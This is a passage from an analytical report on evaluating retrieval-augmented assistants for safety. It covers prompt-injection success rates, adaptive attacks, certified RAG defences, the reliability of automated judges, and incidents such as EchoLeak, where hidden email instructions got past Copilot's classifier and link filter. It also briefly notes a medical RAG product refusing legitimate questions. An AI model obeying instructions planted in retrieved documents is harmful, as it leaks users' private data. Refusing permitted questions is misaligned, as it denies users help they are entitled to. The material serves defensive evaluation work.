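A small, informal study suggests that the second term depends heavily on the rest of the prompt. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* had models summarise batches of logs. With ten logs, one of them containing an attack, the attack succeeded in 60.4% of runs on average. With 100 logs, several of them containing the attack, the malicious text still reached the model every time but succeeded in only 1.2% of runs. The benefits assistant puts five chunks in its prompt, so it is closer to the ten-log case. These results need replication, but they are a good reason not to use an attack success rate measured on a system that retrieves a different number of documents.

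### Large collections of similar attacks

Running thousands of attacks may not make up for these problems. A study by He and colleagues found that training a model on a larger collection of successful attacks can protect it less than training it on a smaller one. They used two automated tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to attack the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. They then trained one copy of the model to resist each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with three new attacks. Under the most effective new attack, the copy trained on PISmith's attacks failed 47.5% of the time, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's failed 27.5% of the time.

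He and colleagues attribute this partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it in different words. The tools reward variety, but they measure it by wording, so a rephrased attack can count as new. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist only that trick.

The evidence for this explanation is limited. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that the final test used 40 tasks, so the percentages correspond to 19 failures against 11. If the two copies were equally robust, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. He and his colleagues also chose tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded against the untrained model. However, the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups. They tested agents that read planted text, with no retriever that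 could have missed it.

In *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, the cloud computing company Lambda describes similar repetition in a contest it ran with the University of California, Berkeley. Lambda grouped the 1,433 winning attacks and found that many used the same rhetorical pattern on quite different subjects.

Repeated attacks reduce the effective sample, just as repeated questions about one manual do. If the benefits assistant resists 5,000 attacks that all use the same trick, the developer has good evidence about that trick but little about any other. *AutoPI* (2026), an automated attack tool, therefore reports the diversity of its techniques as a separate result. A developer should also report how many distinct techniques a test included.

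### How success grows with the number of tries

If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an attack succeeds on 2% of independent tries, an attacker has an 18% chance of at least one success in 10 tries, 64% in 50 and 87% in 100. A low success rate per try can therefore mean near-certain success for an attacker who keeps trying.

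As with ordinary questions, if 300 independent attacks all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is about 1% per try. At that rate, someone who makes another 300 tries has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The test therefore can't rule out that an attacker with the same resources as the developer would succeed.

Real tries are not independent. If every try succeeds against 2% of targets and no try succeeds against the rest, 50 tries at one target succeed 2% of the time, the same as one try. Most systems are somewhere between this case and full independence. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that attackers beat GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time with one try and 20.0% of the time within 15. Fifteen independent tries at 3.1% would have succeeded 38% of the time. Differences between targets could explain the shortfall, since extra tries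 achieve little against the hardest ones. Attackers beat Opus 5 2.0% of the time within 15 tries, so the gap between the two models was wider after 15 tries than GPT-5.6 Sol's single-try rate alone would suggest.

Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next, so later tries may succeed more often than the first. Zorz reports that standard fixed attacks succeeded less than half a percent of the time against the two small models that He and colleagues trained with their own method. Attackers who revised their text over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. Neither the success rate for one try nor the independence formula can replace a test that lets the attacker adapt.

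The number of tries an attacker gets depends on the threat model. Anyone can keep querying a public assistant unless the office limits queries. An attacker with a malicious letter in the archive gets another try, with no further effort, whenever a claimant's question retrieves it.

### Guarantees against malicious documents

Certified defences do not depend on predicting what attackers will write. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduced one called RobustRAG. It has the model answer from each retrieved document separately, instead of from one prompt containing them all, and then combines the answers in a way that limits the influence of each one.

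A simple vote shows why this can give a guarantee. Suppose the retriever returns k documents, of which at most k′ are malicious, and the model's random choice of words is switched off. Each document produces one vote. In the worst case, the malicious documents replace k′ documents that supported the leading answer, and all vote for the runner-up. The leading answer loses k′ votes and the runner-up gains k′, so the leading answer still wins if

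N₁ − N₂ > 2k′

where N₁ and N₂ are their votes before the attack. Suppose the widow's question retrieves ten documents. Eight support "one month", one supports "two months" and one has no answer. The lead is seven votes, so "one month" wins even if any three of the documents become malicious, whatever the attacker writes in them. RobustRAG's own methods for combining text are more elaborate, so that it can also write longer answers.

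On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly when no documents were malicious, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. For 38% of the questions, its answers were proven to stay correct under any attack within the assumed limit. The other questions had no such proof, though many attacks on them might still fail. In tests with actual attacks, RobustRAG reduced attack success rates from over 90% to about 10%.

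This protection requires running the model once for each document, and it makes it hard to combine a rule in one chunk with an exception in another. The vote also requires several documents that independently support the right answer, but a benefits office may state many of its rules in just one place. If only one page of the housing benefit manual gives the appeal deadline, the correct answer leads by one vote to none, and the condition fails for even one malicious document.

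*PRA-RAG* (2026), a later defence, forms groups of three texts from the eight retrieved, so the model can combine information within a group. But each malicious text then affects more of the results. If one of the eight is malicious, as in the paper's default test, a random group has a 37.5% chance of including it. With two, the chance of including at least one would be 64%.

A certificate holds for a particular question whatever the malicious documents contain, whereas a conformal guarantee is an average over sampled cases. But the certificate holds only if no more than k′ of the retrieved documents are malicious. Someone who sends the office dozens of similar letters might exceed that number. The developer could enforce the limit by allowing, say, only one chunk from the letter archive in each prompt.

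The certificate also doesn't cover harms that don't depend on malicious documents. A user can still ask for harmful help, and the model can still repeat an outdated rule that most of the honest documents support, or reveal private details in a genuine letter.

### Limiting what the system can do

Developers can also reduce the damage that a successful attack causes. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that OWASP, a software security non-profit, advises them to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions. Developers should then restrict what the model can do and where its output can go, for example by giving it fewer tools and permissions. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) recommends isolating agents from other systems, giving them only the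 access they need and monitoring them for unusual behaviour.

For the benefits assistant, ordinary software could remove every link that isn't on a list of official addresses. An attacker might still get the model to write a fraudulent link, but claimants would never see it. The software could also check a claimant's identity and search only that person's letters, so that other claimants' letters never enter the prompt and the model can't reveal an illness mentioned in them. In both cases, the safety claim depends on code with fixed rules, which the developer can check much more thoroughly than a language model.

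Direct evidence that such controls withstand adaptive attackers is still limited. Narisetty (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested fixed rules enforced outside the model. The result was consistent with these rules being harder to beat than attempts to detect attacks inside the model, but Narisetty does not claim to have established this. Controls can also contain mistakes, such as allowing an official address that redirects to any site the attacker names.

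Restrictions on links, records and tools can't prevent every harm. The benefits assistant must be able to tell claimants about deadlines, so a malicious letter could still lead it to tell the widow "two months". The office could reduce that risk by letting the assistant take deadlines only from manuals that the office's editors control.

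## How far automated safety judges can be trusted

Most reported failure rates for retrieval-augmented systems are based on another model's labels. An and colleagues' main experiment produced about 185,000 answers. At two minutes per answer, one person working full time would need more than three years to label them. If the benefits developer also uses an automated judge, "no unsafe answers in 300" means only that the judge flagged none.

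### Sensitivity, specificity and kappa

A judge can miss an unsafe answer or flag a safe one. Its sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe answers it passes. The table gives invented results for 1,000 answers that people also labelled.

| Human label | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Safe | 18 | 882 | 900 |

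The sensitivity is 70/100 = 0.70 and the specificity is 882/900 = 0.98. The judge and the people agree on 95.2% of the answers, but two labellers who both call most answers safe will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each labeller assigned labels at random, at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the table, p_e is 0.83 and kappa is 0.72.

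Kappa also depends on how common unsafe answers are. If only 1% of the answers were unsafe, the same judge would agree with people more often, 97.7% of the time, but kappa would fall to 0.37. A judge that never flagged anything would agree 99% of the time and have a kappa of 0. For a system that rarely fails, high percentage agreement is therefore weak evidence that the judge can find the failures.

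### Disagreement between judges

Indira Saravanan and Fraser used three judges built to detect harmful text: Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard. Kappa was 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the two pairs that included ShieldGemma. The table gives the percentage of responses that each judge flagged, averaged over all models and conditions.

| Subject of the question | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
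|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8 | 0.2 | 16.2 |
| Financial crimes | 17.2 | 0.8 | 23.0 |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0 | 4.2 | 22.2 |
| Assault | 8.2 | 26.0 | 23.0 |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8 | 33.0 | 19.0 |
| All subjects | 14.1 | 16.9 | 19.6 |

The totals are fairly close, but the judges flagged different things. ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit content, none of which clearly covers fraud. Because the benchmark required flags from two judges, its result for fraud depended almost entirely on whether Llama Guard and WildGuard agreed.

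Agreement between judges can't show how many unsafe answers they all miss. The three judges check for harmful content, not mistakes about benefit rules, so they could agree perfectly while all passing an answer that wrongly gives the widow two months to appeal.

Faithfulness scores also vary between judges. Levy and colleagues scored their pipelines with GPT-5.1 and repeated the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which changed the scores but not the ranking of the complete pipelines. On 220 examples, scores from a third judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed only moderately with those from GPT-5.1 (kappa 0.35, correlation 0.44). Levy and colleagues therefore treat a single judge's scores as approximate and base their main claims on rankings.

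Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same pattern with larger differences in the rates. They built RAGLens, which detects unsupported statements, and had Llama2-7B revise 450 of its own answers using RAGLens's warnings. Three models judged the original and revised answers, and two people judged a subset of 45. The table gives the percentage of answers with unsupported or contradicted content.

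| Answers | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | o3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.8 | 37.8 | 64.4 | 71.1 |
| Revised after a general warning | 42.2 | 36.4 | 60.4 | 62.2 |
| Revised with the doubtful words marked | 39.1 | 34.2 | 58.9 | 55.6 |

Every judge ranked the three versions in the same order, but o3 found 1.7 times as many unfaithful answers as GPT-4o did in the same original texts. The margin of error on the human figures is about 13 points or more, which is too wide to show which model was closest to the truth.

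### Why comparisons hold up better than rates

A judge's errors change the observed rate in a predictable way:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose two systems have true failure rates of 1% and 5%, and the judge has the sensitivity of 0.70 and specificity of 0.98 from the invented table. It will flag about 2.7% of the first system's answers and 5.4% of the second's. The judge ranks the systems correctly, but both rates are wrong, and a fivefold difference looks twofold. The observed difference is the true difference multiplied by J, where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1. As long as J is positive and the samples are large, the ranking will be correct.

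This works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested that assumption on exam questions with known answers. In biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. When Fiedler applied one model's error rates to both, the corrected comparison could favour the less accurate model with high confidence. Even in mathematics, where the judges did better, Mistral Large's raw verdicts put the two models 4.6 points apart, although their true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points.

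Retrieval can also change a judge's error rates. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) gave five judges the same answers to harmful questions, with and without harmless retrieved documents. The documents changed 8.4% of the verdicts on average. Of 150 changed verdicts that the researchers labelled by hand, 64% had gone from right to wrong. A single document caused most of the changes. Neither more reasoning nor a prompt designed for such documents helped much.

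If a judge sees documents only when the system uses retrieval, a comparison with and without retrieval measures changes in the judge as well as in the system. Changes in the judge are unlikely to explain all of An and colleagues' results, because some of the differences were very large. Their judge, Llama Guard 2, flagged only 0.3% of Llama-3-8B's answers without documents, so it wrongly flagged at most about 0.3% of the safe ones. With retrieval, it flagged 9.2%, and false alarms alone could explain that rise only if they became about 30 times as common.

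### Correcting an observed rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving the equation above for the true rate. The result is a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic and screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 3% of the benefits assistant's answers, with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.98. The corrected unsafe rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01/0.68, or about 1.5%. Of 1,000 answers, about 15 would be unsafe. The judge would catch about 10 of those and wrongly flag about 20 safe ones, so two thirds of its flags would be false alarms.

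When failures are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. With a specificity of 0.97 instead of 0.98, the corrected rate would be zero, and with 0.99 it would be 2.9%. To know the specificity to within half a percentage point, the developer would need people to label about 3,000 safe answers.

The judge's error rates are themselves estimates, and Lee and colleagues include that uncertainty in the confidence interval. Before some small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is

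[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + θ² · s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁] / (s₀ + s₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate in n answers, and θ is the corrected rate. The specificity s₀ comes from m₀ answers that people labelled safe, and the sensitivity s₁ comes from m₁ answers that they labelled unsafe. Suppose the 3% comes from 300 answers, and the developer estimated the judge's error rates from 200 safe and 50 unsafe answers. With the adjustments, the 95% interval around the corrected 1.5% runs from 0% to about 6%. When θ is small, the formula's sensitivity term is close to zero, so labelling more safe answers narrows the interval far more than labelling more unsafe ones.

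*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to GPT-5.4's judgements of whether items from different reviews of the same scientific paper were similar. The researchers checked the judge on 164 human-labelled pairs, and it correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. To calculate the intervals, they repeatedly resampled whole papers, since pairs from one paper are related, and drew new values for the judge's error rates each time. The benefits developer could resample whole sources in the same way. But the method assumes that the judge's error rates were constant across all 65,704 pairs, and a similar assumption would be harder to defend for ten manuals and a letter archive.

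### When the judge flags nothing

When a judge flags no answers, its sensitivity is the main concern. If it never flags a safe answer, the probability that it flags a random answer is sensitivity × p, where p is the true failure rate. Finding no flags in 300 answers puts an upper bound of about 1% on that product, so the upper bound on p is 1% divided by the sensitivity, which is 1.4% at a sensitivity of 0.70 and 2.5% at 0.40.

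The developer also has to estimate the judge's sensitivity. If the judge caught 14 of 20 known unsafe answers, the estimate is 0.70, but the true value could be below 0.50. Dividing the permitted 5% error equally between the two estimates gives an overall 95% bound of about 2.7%.

The correction formula can also give an impossible result. If the judge flags none of 300 answers and its specificity is 0.98, the formula estimates the failure rate at −2.9%. A judge with that specificity should have wrongly flagged about six of them, so the error rates measured earlier probably don't apply to these answers.

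No correction helps if the judge can't detect the harm at all. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their own company's assistant for ordering food and drink, which did not use RAG. Its automated quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The judge had often recorded such problems, writing 114 notes about faulty orders or confirmations in a set of 220 conversations. But its scoring form covered only intent, personalisation and brand voice, and 113 of those notes were filed under brand voice. The scores did not affect the gate anyway, because it failed a conversation only if the system broke down or a fixed check failed.

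The developer therefore needs to know the sensitivity of the whole checking process, including the form and the software that acts on it. An automated judge of answers about benefits would need a category for answers based on outdated rules, which a faithfulness score misses. To test the process, the developer could insert answers with known errors and check whether the final count includes them.

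### Judges on unfamiliar documents

Lee and colleagues show that the correction can still work when the mix of safe and unsafe answers changes, provided that the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is safe. A new source can break that condition by changing the kinds of mistakes as well as their number. For example, a judge may detect an invented date in a news summary but miss that an answer leaves out an exception to a benefits rule.

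RAGLens detects unfaithful answers from patterns in a language model's internal activity. To measure how well it transfers between datasets, Xiong and colleagues trained it on one dataset of human-labelled answers and tested it on others. The table gives its AUROC scores with Llama2-7B. AUROC is the chance that the detector ranks a random unfaithful answer as more suspicious than a random faithful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

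| Training dataset | Tested on RAGTruth | Tested on AggreFact | Tested on TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| AggreFact | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| TofuEval | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

The detector trained on AggreFact scored 0.83 on AggreFact data but did almost no better than guessing on RAGTruth. With the larger Llama2-13B, the RAGTruth score fell to 0.47. Training on RAGTruth transferred better, probably because it covers several tasks while the other two datasets each cover one. These models are old, and a detector trained this way may behave differently from a large model that follows written judging instructions. Still, the results clearly show that a good score on one dataset may not carry over to another.

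*ragR*, a 2026 paper by Rehman, Lu and colleagues, tested a prompted judge, GPT-4o-mini, on three documents: an anatomy textbook, a UNESCO policy brief and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The judge and two people checked whether the retrieved text supported each statement in the answers. The table compares the two people's verdicts with each other and with the judge's.

| Document | Statements | Agreement, two people | Kappa, two people | Agreement, judge and people | Kappa, judge and people |
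|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy textbook | 131 | 95.4% | 0.60 | 90.1% | 0.26 |
| Policy brief | 175 | 95.4% | 0.62 | 93.1% | −0.01 |
| *Alice* | 77 | 96.1% | 0.75 | 90.3% | 0.30 |

Rehman and colleagues describe the judge's agreement with the people as strong to very strong. That is fair for average scores, because nearly every statement was supported. For a safety claim, the few unsupported statements matter most, and the judge and the people seldom picked the same ones. Kappa tends to be low when one label is rare, but the two people had a kappa of at least 0.60 with each other on the same statements, so rarity can't explain the whole gap. The worst result was on the policy brief, which of the three documents is most like a benefits manual. The study used only 30 questions per document, all answerable from the text, and a small model as the judge. A stronger judge might do better, but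 the developer would have to check it on the office's own documents.

Specialist test sets can help in choosing a judge. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026) provides 968 manually validated claims for testing evaluators of legal RAG systems. The survey *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) cites work in which judging answers against retrieved legal documents brought scores closer to lawyers' assessments. Giving a judge the relevant rules may therefore improve its verdicts on specialist questions, although She and colleagues found that harmless documents can change a general safety judge's verdicts.

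### How much human labelling a claim needs

The benefits office may not need an automated judge for 300 answers, because one adviser could label them in about ten hours at two minutes each. A judge becomes useful when the developer wants to test many configurations or thousands of questions.

Suppose the judge evaluates 10,000 answers and flags 300. If advisers check only those 300, they will learn how many flags are false alarms but not how many failures the judge missed. They also need to label a random sample of the other 9,700. If they label 300 of those and find none unsafe, the 95% upper confidence bound is about 1% of the unflagged answers, or about 96 unsafe answers. Without a reliable estimate of the judge's sensitivity, the bound on missed failures depends on how many unflagged answers people have checked, not on how many answers the judge has evaluated.

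The sample should cover every source, because the judge may work well on manuals and badly on letters. Advisers would have to label 59 unflagged answers from each source, and find none unsafe, to bring the upper bound on the unsafe share of that source's unflagged answers down to 5%. For ten sources that is 590 answers, or about 20 hours of labelling.

To estimate sensitivity, the developer also needs unsafe answers, but a system that rarely fails produces few of them. The developer could collect failures from earlier versions of the assistant, remove the page that answers a question, or have an adviser add realistic errors to correct answers. Obvious errors would make the judge look more sensitive than it is, so these cases should include subtle ones, such as a missing exception or a deadline from last year's rules. The developer should keep these cases separate from the random sample, since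 they can't show how often the assistant fails.

The people who label the answers need to know benefits law. Rehman and colleagues told their annotators to use only the displayed text. That is right for measuring faithfulness, but catching an outdated deadline requires an adviser who knows the current one. Experts can also disagree. The two people in Xiong and colleagues' study agreed on only 78.3% of the judgements. At least two advisers should therefore label some of the same answers independently, settle disagreements by a rule chosen in advance and report how often they disagreed.

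## Studies of deployed systems and reported incidents

Evidence from systems in use depends on fewer assumptions about how test conditions relate to real ones. The benefits developer and the advisers choose the test questions before release, but claimants then ask whatever they like, and the office's documents may not be in good order. The answers also come from the whole product, with the retriever, prompt, model, filters and web page working together.

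Observers have less control over a deployed product than they would in an experiment. People outside the company usually don't know the model version, the prompt or the number of documents, and they can't change one of these while keeping the rest fixed. The product may also answer differently next month. Observers can often show that a product failed without learning why, or whether it still fails.

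### Legal research tools advertised as free of hallucination

In 2023 and 2024, companies that sell legal research tools told lawyers that retrieval had largely solved the problem of invented law. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, made similar claims. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford-led study, tested three of these products with 202 questions. The researchers registered the questions publicly in advance so they couldn't later select the ones that made the tools look bad.

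Eighty questions concerned general legal research, 70 concerned differences between jurisdictions or changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers graded the answers by hand. They called an answer hallucinated if it made a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim, and incomplete if it was a refusal or gave correct information without citations. An independent grader relabelled 48 answers and agreed with the original labels on 85.4% of them (kappa 0.77). The table gives percentages of all questions, with a range where the paper reports two slightly different figures.

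| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41–42 | 25 | 33 |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19–20 | 62 | 17 |

The margin of error is about five percentage points for the 17% figures and six or seven for the 33% figure. All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval, so retrieval probably helped. But Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate only because it gave so few complete answers. Among answers that were either accurate or hallucinated, the hallucinated share was about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and 46% for Ask Practical Law AI.

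LexisNexis's promise could be true in a narrow sense, because its links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues object that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would also meet that standard. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, it returned a real case that a different judge had decided.

The products list the documents they retrieve, so the researchers could infer likely causes of the hallucinations. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers and 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", for example, Lexis+ AI used a source on moral turpitude, an unrelated term with a similar name. Westlaw often retrieved relevant text but misinterpreted it, sometimes reporting the opposite of what the court had decided.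 The two products therefore need different repairs, which can't be identified from their overall error rates.

Westlaw also stated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after the model had written the answer and left out any case marked as bad law. If so, a safeguard removed the citation that a lawyer needed to catch the error. A benefits office that suppressed links to superseded pages could cause the same harm, because an old deadline could still appear in the answer without its source.

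### The vendors' replies

The first version of the study covered only Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI. Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) reports the companies' responses. Thomson Reuters said that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for work it wasn't meant to do, and that they should have used Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. The company had refused the researchers' three requests for access to that tool. It then granted access, and the tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

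LexisNexis said its own data suggested a much lower rate, and that a version released in late April 2024, just as the tests ended, fixed many of the problems. The company also used the first version of the study in its marketing, under the title *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*.

Thomson Reuters responded to the Westlaw results by saying that its internal tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". In those tests, two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. The company suggested that the study included kinds of questions that customers rarely or never ask.

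Both figures could be correct for the questions they are meant to represent. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and don't claim to estimate the failure rate in everyday use, since only the vendors know what lawyers ask. But the mix of questions probably can't explain the whole gap. The products were generally most accurate on false-premise questions, which are among the least typical of real work, and they still hallucinated on ordinary research questions. The definition of an error may matter more. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, and a single false statement counted against an answer. Thomson Reuters's reply doesn't define an accurate answer or include the questions, so outsiders can't check which explanation is right.

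### Tests of newer legal products

Magesh and colleagues published the final version of their study in 2025 with the same main results, but by then it described old products. Lexis+ AI's answers had changed even during the tests. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study covers neither Protégé, which LexisNexis released in January 2025, nor Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August.

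*VLAIR*, by the evaluation company Vals AI, tested newer tools using answers collected in July 2025. Law firms supplied 200 questions, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Three legal products and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78% overall, while lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%. Counting only the questions each tool answered, ChatGPT scored 80% on accuracy, and the legal products averaged the same. On citations, the legal products averaged six points higher than ChatGPT.

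These scores don't convert directly into hallucination rates, because graders could give partial marks, and lawyers lost marks for short answers that left out expected points. The questions also specified which jurisdiction to search, which made retrieval easier. Scores were 14 points lower on average for questions involving more than one jurisdiction.

Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders are missing from the test, which is a larger gap for anyone who wants to know about the Westlaw and Lexis products. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) says that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public. Vendors have more reason to withdraw poor results than good ones, so the published scores may be higher than those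 of the field as a whole, however carefully Vals AI graded them. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

The comparison with lawyers is still useful because few of the studies of retrieval systems measure a human baseline. A benefits office that replaces or supplements human advisers needs to know how often those advisers give a wrong deadline.

### News answers in 18 countries

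The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested whether faults in news answers were confined to particular places or products. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, evaluated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about news and current affairs in June and July 2025.

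According to the EBU (2025), 45% of the four assistants' answers had at least one significant issue. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%, and 20% had major accuracy issues. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* notes that Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers. If each assistant supplied about a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%, so the combined 45% does not describe any of the four well.

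The 20% figure is more relevant to the benefits assistant, because a missing attribution can be serious in journalism without misleading anyone about the facts. The sourcing results call for some caution because the broadcasters' own journalists did the grading, and broadcasters have an interest in how assistants credit their work. However, the graders knew the subject matter well.

The study's main strength is its breadth. Similar faults appeared across countries, languages and products, so a local explanation, such as one broadcaster's awkward website, is unlikely. The figures are less suitable for tracking change over time. The full BBC/EBU report describes improvements since an earlier BBC study but cautions that results from many publishers can't be compared directly with results from one. The accompanying toolkit lists inappropriate sensitivity to prompt wording among the assistants'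 faults, so the problem found in paraphrasing experiments also occurs in finished products.

### Answers in medical consultations

Medical researchers have come closer to studying real use. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, published in 2025, patients discussed a procedure with a doctor and ChatGPT before giving consent. Physicians graded the answers to 91 questions from these consultations. The paper reports hallucinations in 5 of 52 answers (10%) when ChatGPT could retrieve from a document of frequently asked questions, and in 15 of 39 (38%) when it couldn't.

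The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though the two versions answered different questions. The rate with retrieval is much less certain, because even if the 52 answers were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound would be about 19%.

In four of the five failures, the document contained no information on the patient's question, so the model answered from memory. A test using only questions that the document answers would have missed most of the failures. The supervising doctors could correct a false answer on the spot, but a claimant using the benefits assistant alone has no one to do this.

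Other medical tests are too small to support strong claims about safety. In *Can Large Language Models Match MS Specialist Training?*, two clinicians found no clearly wrong answer from Prof. Valmed, a medical RAG product, on 21 open questions about multiple sclerosis. With so few questions, the upper bound on its rate of wrong answers is above 13%. Prof. Valmed also sometimes refused legitimate medical questions as outside its expertise. *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* found no significant advantage for two medical RAG products over ChatGPT-5 Thinking. The large benefit of retrieval in the consent study may therefore depend on having a short document written for the purpose.

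### Three security failures

Security researchers have found weaknesses in retrieval products that large companies had released. In each case below, the defences or the repair suggests what the company had assumed.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions from a company's emails and files. An outsider could send one email containing hidden instructions, and if Copilot retrieved it, Copilot could disclose private data without the recipient clicking on anything. Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks.

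Microsoft had anticipated this kind of attack. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the attack got past both a classifier for hidden instructions and a control that removes links. These defences were wrongly assumed to stop whatever text an outsider wrote. Testing each defence separately on known attacks can't establish that. The benefits office's list of permitted links would need to be tested against adaptive attackers, with the retriever, the model and the web page all connected.

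GeminiJack, also an indirect prompt injection, affected Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for searching company data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* attributes the flaw to the boundary between content in data sources and the instructions the model processes. The product relied on the model to treat retrieved text only as information, but the model could also follow instructions in it. An evaluation that used only genuine company documents would not have tested that assumption.

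Noma Security, which found the flaw, reported it in June 2025, and Google resolved it by November, according to SC Media. Google changed how the product interacts with its retrieval and indexing systems and separated it from another search service. After changes this large, a customer would need to repeat any earlier tests of answer quality.

A third failure involved no attacker. In September 2025, Google discovered that one of its services for businesses had sent some responses to the wrong recipients. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* reports that the fault affected only certain models from other companies, and only during streaming, in which the answer arrives piece by piece. Grading the answers could not have detected the fault, because a letter about a claimant's illness can be accurate, faithful and safe to show to that claimant, yet be a serious disclosure if it reaches someone else.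 Testing with one user at a time can't reveal it either, because there is nobody else to receive the answer. The harm indicator h(r) would have to depend on the recipient as well as the response.

### Why incident counts don't give a failure rate

These cases prove that particular failures are possible, and one case is enough to refute a claim that a failure never happens. They don't show how often it happens. The number of reported incidents depends on three quantities:

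reported incidents = N × p × d

Here N is the number of queries, p is the failure rate and d is the share of failures that someone notices and reports. Suppose the benefits office receives ten complaints after a million queries. The failure rate is 0.001% if every harmed claimant complains, but 1% if only one in a thousand does.

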